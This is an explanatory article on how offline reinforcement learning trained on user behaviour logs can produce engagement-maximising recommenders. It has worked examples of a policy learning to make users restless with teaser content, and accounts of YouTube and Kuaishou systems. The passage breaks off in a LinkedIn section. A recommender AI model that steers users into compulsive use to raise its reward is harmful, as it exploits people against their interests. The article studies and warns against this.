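# Misuse of offline reinforcement learning on user behaviour logs: engagement, addiction and manipulation

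## What offline reinforcement learning is and why behaviour logs raise concern

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results, without trying anything new while it trains. Much of the research is aimed at hospitals, robots and self-driving cars, where trial and error is slow or dangerous. Consumer internet services hold enormous numbers of records in the same form, showing what the service presented to each user, how the user responded, and what followed. A company can use these behaviour logs to train a program to keep people watching, trading, betting or chatting for longer, and some of the most effective ways of doing that may be against those people's interests.

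### A video feed as a decision problem

Take a feed of short videos. The *state* is everything the system has to go on when it chooses: the last fifty videos this viewer saw, how long the viewer stayed with each, the time of day. The *action* is the choice itself, the next video. The *reward* is a number that the operator wants to be large, such as minutes watched. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. Last comes the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

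r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the minutes watched of the present video, r₁ the minutes watched of the next one, and so on.

The discount factor, γ, has a larger effect than it seems to. Suppose the app can show a viewer either a good three-minute video, after which the viewer puts the phone down, or a one-minute clip that leads on to ten more one-minute clips. With γ at 0, only the present video counts, so the three-minute video scores 3 and the clip scores 1. With γ at 0.9, the chain of clips scores about 6.9, while the three-minute video still scores 3. The chain scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.67. This scoring favours keeping the viewer from putting the phone down, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. At 0.99, a common setting in research, a minute watched a hundred videos from now still counts for 37 per cent of a minute watched now.

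The formal model also includes the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, describes reinforcement learning in general as learning to control a dynamical system. In a video feed, most of that system is the viewer. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), an early warning about social feeds, explicitly defines the state as the content on the screen combined with a partial estimate of the user's "internal" mental state. If a run of videos leaves someone bored, angry or newly keen on conspiracy theories, the state has changed, and a policy can earn reward by causing that change.

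### Prediction, trial and error, and learning from the log

Most people picture a recommender as a supervised model. It is trained on the log to predict how long a viewer would watch each candidate video, and the app shows the video with the highest prediction. Such a system picks the three-minute video every time because it doesn't predict how that choice affects the rest of the viewer's evening.

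The difference is measurable, but less clear-cut than the textbook contrast suggests. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compared a reinforcement learning recommender for music with supervised models. The supervised models were modestly better at predicting the targets they were trained on. The reinforcement learning model was less likely to retrieve tracks with low future reward than a plain next-track predictor was. But a supervised model trained only on positive examples had much the same advantage, so some of the benefit comes from choosing the training examples well.

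Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy on data that an earlier system, the *logging policy*, has already produced. In online reinforcement learning, the program gathers its own data by showing something, observing the response, adjusting its policy and trying again. On a live service, this exposes real people to the choices of a half-trained policy. As Levine and colleagues describe the offline problem, the training process never interacts with the environment, so users encounter the new policy only after training ends. This protects them from an untrained program's mistakes, but it also means that the training run includes no direct observation of how the finished policy affects people.

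Offline reinforcement learning has to estimate what would have happened under different choices. To do better than the logging policy, the new policy has to choose differently from it, but the log records only what happened after the choices actually made. For recommenders, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the logging policy must have had some chance of showing every video the new policy would show, because no reweighting of the data can recover an outcome that nobody observed.

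Commercial systems can combine features of online and offline learning. The same survey describes a 2019 video recommender that retrained continuously on data less than 24 hours old and counted reward over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Each update used logged data, but over weeks the system kept receiving the results of its own recommendations, much as an online learner does.

### What a behaviour log holds and what it leaves out

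A single log entry might record that at 23:40 the app played a cooking clip for a particular account with a particular set of recently watched videos, and that the viewer watched for 48 seconds and swiped on. That entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which is all the algorithm needs. Entries for every swipe by every user add up to a very detailed record of what holds people's attention.

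A behaviour log is a poor account of what users want. A 02:00 timestamp shows that someone was awake, but not that they had to get up at six, had meant to stop an hour earlier, or regretted it the next day. The log does not directly record regret, lost sleep or the user's own plans unless the operator asks about them, so a reward computed from the log alone cannot include them. For a viewer who picked up the phone to fill five minutes, the chain of eleven clips may have been the worse evening, yet the reward computed from the log is more than three times as high for the clips as for the single good video.

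*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, makes the same point about Twitter, whose users presumably share and read to add something to their lives, not to maximise their time on the site. The paper also describes reinforcement learning as powerful because the designer need not understand in advance how recommendations affect viewing behaviour. An operator can therefore end up with a policy that exploits a pattern in human behaviour that no one at the company has described.

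Logs also have less obvious gaps. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted reminder videos late at night. The paper also models a feedback loop in which the system underrates a user's interest in some kind of content and so rarely shows it. The user then gives little evidence of liking that content, and the rating stays low. A feed that rarely prompts people to stop will therefore produce a log with little evidence of how they respond to such prompts, and a policy trained on that log has little basis for trying them.

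### Warnings from inside the field

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning saw early that user data suited their methods. In their tutorial, Levine and colleagues call recommendation and advertising particularly suitable domains because operators can easily collect data by logging user behaviour. They also call these domains "safety critical" because a bad policy may lose a lot of money, and do not cite harm to users as a reason. Elsewhere they give the example of a shop's chatbot that tries to persuade visitors to buy. None of this is sinister in a technical tutorial, but it does show that the field was thinking about operators' losses rather than users'. Levine and colleagues are also frank about how general the method is, saying in effect that anyone with a large enough dataset could turn it into a policy for whatever goal they choose.

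The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that treating users as a reinforcement learning problem might lead a recommender to manipulate and polarise them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) took up this argument, warning that the approach could change users' interests and beliefs over time.

Some researchers who build offline reinforcement learning algorithms have raised the concern directly. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented TD3+BC, a method that adds a single term to an existing algorithm so that the new policy stays close to the actions in the data. Their appendix on broader impact lists "enforcing addictive behavior on social media" among the potentially negative applications of offline reinforcement learning. They expected their own method to have no great effect because it performed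 only slightly better than competing methods, though they thought its simplicity might bring in new users.

Offline reinforcement learning has gained new adopters, including a large platform. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names TD3+BC, an offline method, as the baseline policy on one body of traffic at Douyin, the Chinese short-video app, where the task was to set incentives in an advertising scheme. This is not evidence that the method made anyone use the app compulsively.

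Khan, Nahim and Ju (2026) still raise this concern in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a way to take a policy trained on logs and improve it through live interaction, for problems with very many possible actions. They tested the method on simplified arcade games, text adventures and simulated robots, but recommendation is one of the applications they have in mind. In their impact statement, they warn that recommenders can "manipulate user behavior" if the reward is out of line with users' welfare. They add that any gain in efficiency makes it easier to train such systems for sensitive settings without adequate safety testing.

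These passages are a few sentences long and include no data on users. They show that specialists thought such harm possible, not that a policy has manipulated people in an experiment, still less that a deployed one has hurt them. They are better evidence that an operator who trains a policy on users' behaviour to maximise their use of a service could have foreseen the risk, because the technical literature has described it since 2021 at the latest.

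### Which operators are misusing the method

Three companies could train the same algorithm on identical logs, with minutes watched as the reward, for different reasons. The first wants to find users who cannot stop watching and keep them watching longer. The second wants engagement and continues despite having good reason to think that the feed harms some users. The third is unaware of any problem. All three may end up with policies that have identical parameters, so an outsider could not tell the companies apart by examining the policy alone. The outsider would need evidence of what people at each company knew, what they measured, and why they chose that reward.

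"Misuse" covers deliberate exploitation and knowing disregard. Accounts of manipulation between humans already allow for the second, though some would call it negligence because a company that maximises engagement is using its recommender for the purpose it was built to serve. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means is enough. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar legal argument, suggesting that the test could be the designers' intention or, as in negligence, whether the harm was foreseeable.

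Harm is an accident if the operator neither knew of it nor had reason to suspect it. Accidental harm still matters, because users lose just as much sleep, and many of the safeguards against misuse would also help here. Such ignorance usually doesn't last, because users complain and someone runs an internal study. An operator that carries on unchanged after that is disregarding the harm. A company that avoids the study because it fears the result isn't innocent either.

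### Manipulation and problematic use

There is no agreed definition of manipulation by an AI system. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing proposals along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change the user when doing so can raise its reward. The chain of clips gives a feed such an incentive, and so does a long video series that people finish because they have already spent two hours on it. A policy may not learn to act on the incentive, because the data may be too thin or the training too short. No recommender can get a person addicted in one step, but one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually.

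Intent is an awkward criterion to apply to a system. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it behaves as if it were planning towards some objective. This is separate from the company's intentions, so a feed could meet their test even if everyone who built it meant well. They stress that this does not absolve the designers of responsibility.

Covertness is the most popular criterion for manipulation, but it is imperfect. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is happening. Harm is an imperfect criterion too, since a hidden nudge may leave someone better off. The harm from a feed can also look trivial on any single day. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who leaves laundry undone because they stayed on a platform without wanting to, and notes that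 time lost this way can add up to years.

A workable definition is that a system manipulates a user when it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective they do not know about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar definition. Chatbots with a concealed sales target fit it more clearly than video feeds do, because most viewers have some idea that the app is designed to keep them watching. However, they cannot see which of their weaknesses the policy has found. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree, which seems right for feeds.

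Problematic use is easier to define as use that a person struggles to control and that harms their life at school, at work or with other people. *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic*, a representative Hungarian study, lists six symptoms that researchers often look for: preoccupation, a need for ever more time, use to manage bad moods, failed attempts to cut down, distress when unable to use, and conflict with the rest of life. Hours of use alone are not a symptom. In HBSC's *social media* figures, from a large international survey of adolescents, 11 per cent were classed as problematic users in 2022 and another 32 per cent as intense users. A log of watch time contains the hours of both groups and may hold traces of the difference, such as an app deleted and reinstalled four times in a month, but it does not directly record loss of control.

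"Addiction" is a stronger word, and its use is disputed. Gambling disorder appears as a behavioural addiction in both main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, according to Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026), in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*. Gaming disorder is in ICD-11, while DSM-5-TR lists it only as a condition for further study. Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5 has a diagnosis of social media addiction, as *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* notes. *Problematic Online Dating*, a systematic review, argues against counting frequent or habitual use as a problem, because doing so risks treating ordinary behaviour as illness. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 US adults about Instagram and concluded that habit, rather than genuine addiction, drives most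 people's excessive use, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to use the word less carefully. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), which simulates recommenders and compulsive users, keeps "addiction" in its models while distinguishing social media overuse from dependence on a drug. Whether heavy use harms people is a separate dispute that depends on a different kind of evidence.

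## How a policy is learned from logs

An offline learner is trained on a behaviour log divided into rows, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state, written (s, a, r, s′). It uses these rows to estimate how much reward each action leads to in the long run, and the finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate. The process can be worked through by hand for an invented service with two kinds of item and two kinds of user state.

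### A settled user and a restless one

Suppose a user of a video app is always either settled or restless. The app can show a calm item, which is complete, or a teaser, which breaks off and leaves the viewer wanting more. The reward is minutes watched. A settled user watches a calm item for 10 minutes and stays settled, or watches a teaser for 6 minutes and becomes restless. A restless user watches a calm item for 12 minutes and settles, or watches a teaser for 20 minutes and stays restless.

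A policy that counts only immediate reward shows the settled user the calm item, because 10 is more than 6. Counting later reward takes a *value*, written Q(s, a): the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. Values obey the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. (If the same action can lead to different results, the right-hand side is an average.) Training starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere, and applies the equation to the rows of the log again and again until the values stop changing. Engineers call this use of one estimate to update another *bootstrapping*. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, it allows learning from incomplete sequences, with no need to wait for the total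 reward of a whole episode.

With γ at 0.9, the values develop like this:

| User and item | Minutes now | User afterwards | Value after one pass | After two passes | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, calm item | 10 | settled | 10 | 19 | 177.4 |
| Settled, teaser | 6 | restless | 6 | 24 | 186 |
| Restless, calm item | 12 | settled | 12 | 21 | 179.4 |
| Restless, teaser | 20 | restless | 20 | 38 | 200 |

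In the final values, a restless user who is always shown teasers is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200. Showing a teaser to a settled user is worth 6 + 0.9 × 200 = 186. Showing the calm item instead is worth 10 + 0.9 × 186 = 177.4, because it leaves the user settled and the best next move is then the teaser. So the policy shows the teaser, which loses four minutes now but makes the user restless.

This result holds even when future rewards are heavily discounted. Showing calm items forever is worth 10 / (1 − γ), and showing teasers forever, starting from a settled user, is worth 6 + 20γ / (1 − γ). The teasers are worth more when 14γ > 4, or γ > 2/7 (about 0.29), which is far below the usual 0.99.

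The numbers are invented, so they show only that a policy could learn to make users restless. Restlessness affects what the algorithm learns only because restless users watch for longer.

### Stitching

Suppose the log holds three kinds of episode. In the first, settled users saw one calm item after another. In the second, settled users saw a teaser and then a calm item. In the third, users were already restless when they opened the app, and they saw a run of teasers. No user who started out settled saw two teasers in a row.

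An analyst who searched this log for the best way to treat settled users would choose calm items. Two calm items earned 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and a teaser followed by a calm item earned 6 + 0.9 × 12 = 16.8. Two teasers in a row would earn 24, but no settled user saw that sequence. The Bellman update still finds it because it works row by row. One row records a teaser moving a settled user into the restless state, and a row from a different user's episode supplies the value of a teaser in that state.

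Offline reinforcement learning can combine parts of different logged episodes into a strategy that no single episode contains, which is called *stitching*. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier offline methods relied mainly on Bellman updates to do this implicitly. Because of stitching, finding no manipulative tactics in past sessions is only weak evidence that the next policy learned from them won't be manipulative.

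The stitched value also depends on the untested assumption that users made restless by a teaser behave like users who arrived restless. If users made restless by a teaser tend to close the app in irritation, 186 is far too high.

Real logs make stitching harder still, because no two users are ever in exactly the same state. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) note that episodes almost never cross in realistic problems, so stitching relies on a neural network giving similar values to similar states. They trained agents to move boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter and on moving more boxes than in training. Methods that learn from the total reward of whole episodes, without bootstrapping, could also stitch. Bootstrapping helped slightly,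 but larger networks helped much more. Stitching across the quarters broke down quickly as the number of boxes grew. These agents gathered their own data, so the results may not carry over to fixed logs, but they suggest that larger models could stitch more whichever training method an operator picks.

### Why untried actions look too good

The maximum in the Bellman equation leads to overestimated values when the log is sparse. A network estimates a value for every item in every state, including items that the service never showed to a user in that state. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high. Suppose that 10,000 videos are all truly worth 10 minutes to a viewer, and that the errors in the estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The video with the highest estimate will appear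 to be worth nearly 18 minutes.

*Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) calls this effect the optimizer's curse and warns that the chance of failure at deployment tends to rise with the number of possible actions. Recommenders can have millions of possible actions. Bootstrapping then spreads the error back through the session, because an inflated value in one state enters the target for the state before it.

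An online learner would show the overrated video and lower its estimate when the viewer swiped away, but an offline learner gets no such correction. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the policy's real performance improved and then fell sharply as offline training continued, while the estimated values climbed. Adding more data did not generally prevent the fall.

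### Two pessimistic methods

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly. A related method keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built pessimism into the training of the values. Their method chooses Q to minimise

α · (average Q of the actions the new policy favours − average Q of the logged actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

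where the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the new policy choosing the next action. The squared term pulls the values towards what the log supports. The term in brackets pushes down the value of whatever the new policy likes and pushes up the value of what the logging policy did. The weight α sets how strong that pressure is. Kumar and colleagues proved that with α large enough, the estimated value of the new policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. On many of their robot and game tests the method earned two to five times the reward of earlier ones.

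TD3+BC, the method of Fujimoto and Gu, restrains the policy instead. It suits actions that are numbers, such as the size of a discount. Training chooses the policy π to maximise the average over the log of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the action that the new policy would take and a is the action in the log. The first term rewards high value, and the second, known as behaviour cloning, charges for distance from the logged action. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that measuring watch time in seconds instead of minutes makes no difference to the balance. Across 15 simulated robot datasets TD3+BC scored 979 in total, against 764 for conservative Q-learning and 595 for plain imitation of the log.

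They also found that every offline method they tested produced policies whose results varied widely between episodes, even when the average was good, and they could not solve this problem. In a consumer service, a good average could likewise hide a group of users who fare badly under the policy.

Both methods are several years old, though TD3+BC was still the baseline in the 2026 work at Douyin.

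### What pessimism blocks

For the settled user, with a penalty subtracted from the teaser's value, the policy goes back to the calm item only when the penalty exceeds 86. That is the difference between the teaser's value of 186 and the value of showing calm items for ever, which is 100. A penalty of 8.6, the gap between 186 and the calm item's 177.4, isn't enough because the 177.4 already assumes a teaser on the next turn, so the penalty lowers that figure too.

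Whether a pessimistic method imposes such a penalty depends on how often the tactic appears in the log. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the method lowers the estimated value of a policy that always shows teasers to settled users by about α · (1/q − 1) at that step, where q is the share of logged choices for settled users that were teasers. With α = 1, and leaving aside sampling error and the small penalties on other steps, the penalty is 99 if 1 per cent of those choices were teasers, and the calm item has the higher estimated value. If 5 per cent were teasers, the penalty is only 19, and the teaser has a much higher estimated value than the calm item.

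The penalty depends on how unusual a choice is, regardless of how it affects the user. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, leaving approximation error aside, the gap between conservative Q-learning's estimated value and the true value shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the logging policy. Pessimism therefore keeps a policy near its log. This blocks untried tactics, including manipulative ones that stitching or a lucky error might otherwise find. It does little against harmful tactics that the old system already used, and it may penalise rare choices that benefit the user, such as a prompt to take a break.

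Some methods use looser constraints, which limit which actions a policy may take but not how often it takes each one. Levine and colleagues favour these in principle over constraints on frequency, because a policy forced to copy the log's proportions may never reach the best strategy that the log supports. Under the looser constraints, a tactic that made up 5 per cent of the log can become the policy's only tactic.

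### Practising on simulated users

Another approach is to learn a model of the user from the log and train the policy on that model. The model predicts how a user in a given state will respond to an item and what state will follow. In the worked example, the model would learn the four rows of the table. The policy could then show two teasers in a row to any number of simulated users, and learn the stitched tactic before any real settled user had seen it.

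The policy may also exploit the model's mistakes. Levine and colleagues describe how optimisation seeks out states and actions for which the model wrongly predicts high reward, which can make the policy far worse in reality than in simulation. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, start from a framework that deals with this by training on a reduced reward,

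reduced reward = predicted reward − λ · penalty

where the penalty is meant to reflect how far the model's predictions may be from reality.

Gao and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, found that pessimism has a drawback, because pessimistic recommenders kept returning to whatever was already popular in the log. In 322 million interactions by about 27,000 users of a video service, the team found that the more a user's viewing repeated the same categories, the less likely that user was to come back the next day. The pattern held in nearly all groups of similarly active users. It is a correlation, and next-day return measures engagement, though the team interprets it as satisfaction. Their method relaxes the pessimism in states where the logging policy had varied its choices.

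### Asking a model for a high return

Return-conditioned sequence models do not use the Bellman equation. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of network as a language model. It is trained to predict the action in the log from a user's state and the total reward g that the episode went on to earn. In use, the operator enters a high g, and the model produces the actions that tended to go with it in the log.

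Return-conditioned supervised learning is simpler and often more stable than bootstrapping, but Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) found in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that it needs much stronger conditions. One is that luck has little effect on returns. In one of their examples, one action always earns slightly less than 1, while a gamble earns 1 on rare occasions and nothing otherwise. A model asked for a return of exactly 1 always gambles, because only the gamble ever produced that return.

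Return-conditioned models are also weak at stitching, which means combining steps from different episodes into a better path. For example, someone might ask for 24 minutes over two items from a settled user, which no logged episode achieved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed a similar problem, in which the log contained each step of the best path but never the whole path. Bootstrapping finds that path, but a return-conditioned model takes it at most half the time, and never with the usual way of setting g. In a simulated navigation task that required stitching, the Decision Transformer failed on even the easier of two datasets. TD3+BC, a bootstrapping method, struggled on the harder one, so bootstrapping does not always achieve stitching either.

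An operator could not rely on this weakness as a safeguard, because researchers are working to remove it. *Reinformer* (2024), for example, changes the training objective so that a sequence model aims for the highest return available from each state, partly to restore stitching.

### Estimating performance from old logs

Before releasing a new policy, an operator will want to know how well it would do. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from logs that a different policy produced. The basic tool is *importance weighting*, which counts a logged session more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it:

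estimated value = (1/n) · Σ wᵢGᵢ

Here n is the number of sessions, Gᵢ is the discounted reward of session i, and wᵢ is the session's weight. To calculate the weight, divide the new policy's probability of making each choice in the session by the logging policy's, then multiply the results together. Suppose a session has one choice, and the logging policy chose a teaser 10 per cent of the time, while the new policy would choose it 80 per cent of the time. Sessions with the teaser then count eight times over, and the others count for about 0.22 each. Training can also use the same weights directly.

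This weighting works well for short sessions, but over long ones the product of the probability ratios can become very large. Suppose the old policy chose between calm items and teasers with equal probability, and the new policy always shows teasers. Only about one 20-item session in a million then matches the new policy, and that session is counted about a million times. The estimate may be right on average but too inaccurate in any single case to be useful.

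Several methods reduce the problem. One leaves out the weights for later choices when counting an earlier reward, since those choices cannot have affected it. The *doubly robust* estimator combines the weights with a learned model and is correct on average if either the logging probabilities or the model is right. Levine and colleagues still judge importance weighting most suitable when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one.

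A stitched tactic is about the worst case for an estimate that weights logged sessions. No logged session that starts with a settled user contains two teasers in a row, so every such session gets a weight of zero, and the estimated value of the two-teaser plan is zero. The Bellman update on the same log gives the plan a value of 186. The operator would have to show real settled users two teasers in a row to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

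*Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* adds that training and evaluation errors may be linked when both use the same log. In the extreme case, a policy trained and tested with the same weights looks optimal no matter how bad it is.

Much published research used a cruder test. The same paper found 24 studies of sequential recommendation by reinforcement learning that evaluated their systems offline, and 22 of them checked whether the system gave a high rank to the item the user chose next. That test favours systems that imitate the log and ignores any effect of a recommendation on what the user does later. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, also note that evaluators of recommenders often treat each recommendation as a separate decision, and warn that this can be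 inaccurate when actions are linked over time. A one-step test of the example would score the teaser at 6 and the calm item at 10, and would not measure the change in the user.

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value covers only the reward. If the reward is minutes watched, a policy that increases viewing time by making users restless gets an excellent score.

### Deployment, new logs and retraining

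The description so far assumes a fixed log, but on a live service each deployed policy produces the log for its successor. Levine and colleagues mention the older terms "pure" batch learning, which uses one unchanging dataset, and "growing" batch learning, which keeps adding to it. Commercial recommendation and notification systems can fall anywhere between the two, and the constantly retrained 2019 video recommender is near the growing end.

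A policy can't test its estimates on users while it is learning offline, but retraining it on new logs can correct its mistakes. If the first policy overrates a video, users swipe away, the new log records this, and the next policy rates the video more accurately. Over several rounds, this amounts to trial and error on users, with a delay of hours or weeks between showing a video and learning from the response.

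It also weakens the protection that pessimism gave. Suppose again that 1 per cent of the logged choices for settled users were teasers, so that the penalty of 99 keeps the policy on calm items. Then a marketing promotion raises the share to 2 per cent. The penalty falls to 49, showing teasers is now worth about 137 compared with 100 for calm items, and the next policy shows teasers to every settled user. In the log that this policy produces, teasers are the normal choice and carry no penalty. Calm items are now rare, so pessimism discourages later policies from returning to them.

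## Recommendation and notification systems already trained this way

Large services have run this cycle of training, deployment and retraining for years. YouTube, Kuaishou, LinkedIn and Pinterest have published accounts of systems that choose recommendations or notifications for their effect on later use, and have reported results from tests on live users. Only LinkedIn's systems use offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense. YouTube's and Kuaishou's systems keep learning from fresh data while they run, and Pinterest's is a prediction model whose training targets include longer-term outcomes.

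### How much of a feed a policy controls

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how large video services usually produce a feed, using four programs in sequence. The first picks a short list of candidates from the whole catalogue. The second predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as the chance of a click and the time spent watching. The third combines those predictions into a single score and sorts the candidates by it. The fourth adjusts the order, for example to add variety.

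A reinforcement learning policy usually either picks candidate videos or sorts them, but not both. A policy that picks candidates can select a video without being able to ensure that the app shows it, while one that sorts them determines what appears at the top of the screen, but only from the candidates it receives.

### YouTube

The constantly retrained video recommender of 2019 was YouTube's. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, built it as one of several programs that propose candidates. The state is a neural network's running summary of the user's history, plus the page, device and time. The action is a video from a catalogue of millions, and the reward reflects clicks or watch time. The algorithm, REINFORCE, doesn't use the Bellman equation. It goes through the log and pushes up the probability of each recommended video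 with a strength of

[π(a|s) / β(a|s)] · R

where R is the discounted reward from that video onwards, π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video, and β is the logging policy's. The log came from a mixture of older policies and other recommenders. The team could not record all their probabilities, so it trained a second network to estimate β.

The ratio covers only the current choice, which avoids the instability of importance weighting over long sessions. R therefore reflects what happened when the old recommenders made the later choices. The policy can learn that a video tends to start a long evening on YouTube under those recommenders, but it has little scope for stitching. Chen and colleagues also ruled out methods that keep each new policy close to the last one, because videos and viewing habits change too quickly.

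This training uses a new batch of logs every few hours, so it mixes offline and online learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the live effects at less than 1 per cent of watch time. These figures come from tests of separate components against a changing control, so adding them together would be a mistake.

YouTube later used reinforcement learning for sorting too, first on the page where people watch videos and then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the state is the user and the list of candidates, and the action is the order in which to show them. The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", which the paper defines by pointing to a metric in earlier work. The system scores each video as

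[p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] · lift

where p(leave) is the chance that the user abandons the list on reaching that video. The lift is the extra future reward if the user clicks, compared with abandoning the list. People who leave one page often come back through another, so the system doesn't count leaving as worth zero.

Suppose video A has a 30 per cent chance of a click, a 5 per cent chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 4, which gives it a score of 3.4. Video B has a 40 per cent chance of a click, a 20 per cent chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 5, which gives it a score of 3.3. B ranks below A even though users are more likely to click on it and a click on it is worth more. The same calculation would make a prompt that persuaded people to stop browsing rank lower.

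This YouTube system controls the ranking for about 1 per cent of traffic, where it occasionally moves a random video to the top to see how users respond. It trains continuously on the past few days of those sessions, so it isn't offline reinforcement learning. In live tests, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent over a hand-designed formula. Accounting for the chance that a user leaves raised it by another 0.66 per cent.

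### Kuaishou

Kuaishou's system has a more direct target, getting people to reopen the app sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) defines returning time as the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. The policy is trained to minimise the discounted sum of these gaps.

The state includes the user's age, gender and location, their viewing history, and the candidate videos. For each candidate, other models predict the watch time and the chances of a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a share, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. The policy's action is to choose a weight between 0 and 4 for each of these eight predictions. The app multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results, and shows the six videos with the highest totals. The policy affects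 which videos appear only through these weights, but it can favour watch time for one user and comments for another, and change the weights at the next request.

The discount factor is 0.95 from one session to the next, but 1 within a session. If requests within a session were discounted too, the reward for an early return would shrink with every request before the user left, and later sessions would hardly count. In training, the team divides each gap between sessions by the predicted gap, so the policy is rewarded for bringing people back sooner than predicted. The policy also gets some reward for watch time and interactions, because a signal that arrives hours or days later is hard to learn from. The team uses separate policies for very active and less active users.

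The live test compared the policy with a standard method for searching for good weights. App openings rose gradually for 80 days, then sharply, and levelled off at 0.45 per cent above the comparison group after day 100. Daily users rose by 0.2 per cent, next-day retention by 0.053 per cent and seventh-day retention by 0.063 per cent. The policy was still training during the test, so it learned from both logged and fresh data. Cai and colleagues tried the usual penalty for departing from logged behaviour, but it either failed to stabilise training or slowed learning too much. They instead gave less weight to samples where the new policy differed most from the old one.

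Other work on short video uses similar controls with different rewards. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) first trains a policy for interactions such as shares and comments, then trains the main policy for watch time while keeping it fairly close to the first. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) also screens policies with a pessimistic offline test before they reach users, followed by more than a month of live testing.

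*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included Kuaishou staff, describes a model trained to favour sessions in proportion to how soon the user returned and how much they had watched. The model set the weights in two of a video platform's three ranking stages. In the first of those two stages, next-day retention rose by 0.015 per cent and watch time by 0.558 per cent. Retention rose more, by 0.069 per cent, in a target group of less active users. Some of these users may have been deliberately cutting down, and a measure of activity can't distinguish them from the people drifting away whom an operator will want to win back.

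AURO, the most recent of these systems, experiments on users by design. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AURO* that a policy must keep adapting because viewing habits change so much. Their system generates several untested sets of weights near its current choice and tries only the one with the highest estimated value, because bad experiments could drive users away. In a two-week test against the system of Cai and colleagues, covering an average of 25 million active users a day, the share of users returning within a week rose by about 0.014 per cent and "unlikes" fell by 1.9 per cent.

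### LinkedIn

LinkedIn's notification systems are the clearest examples of offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense. They control whether a notification is sent, but not its content or what appears in the feed afterwards.

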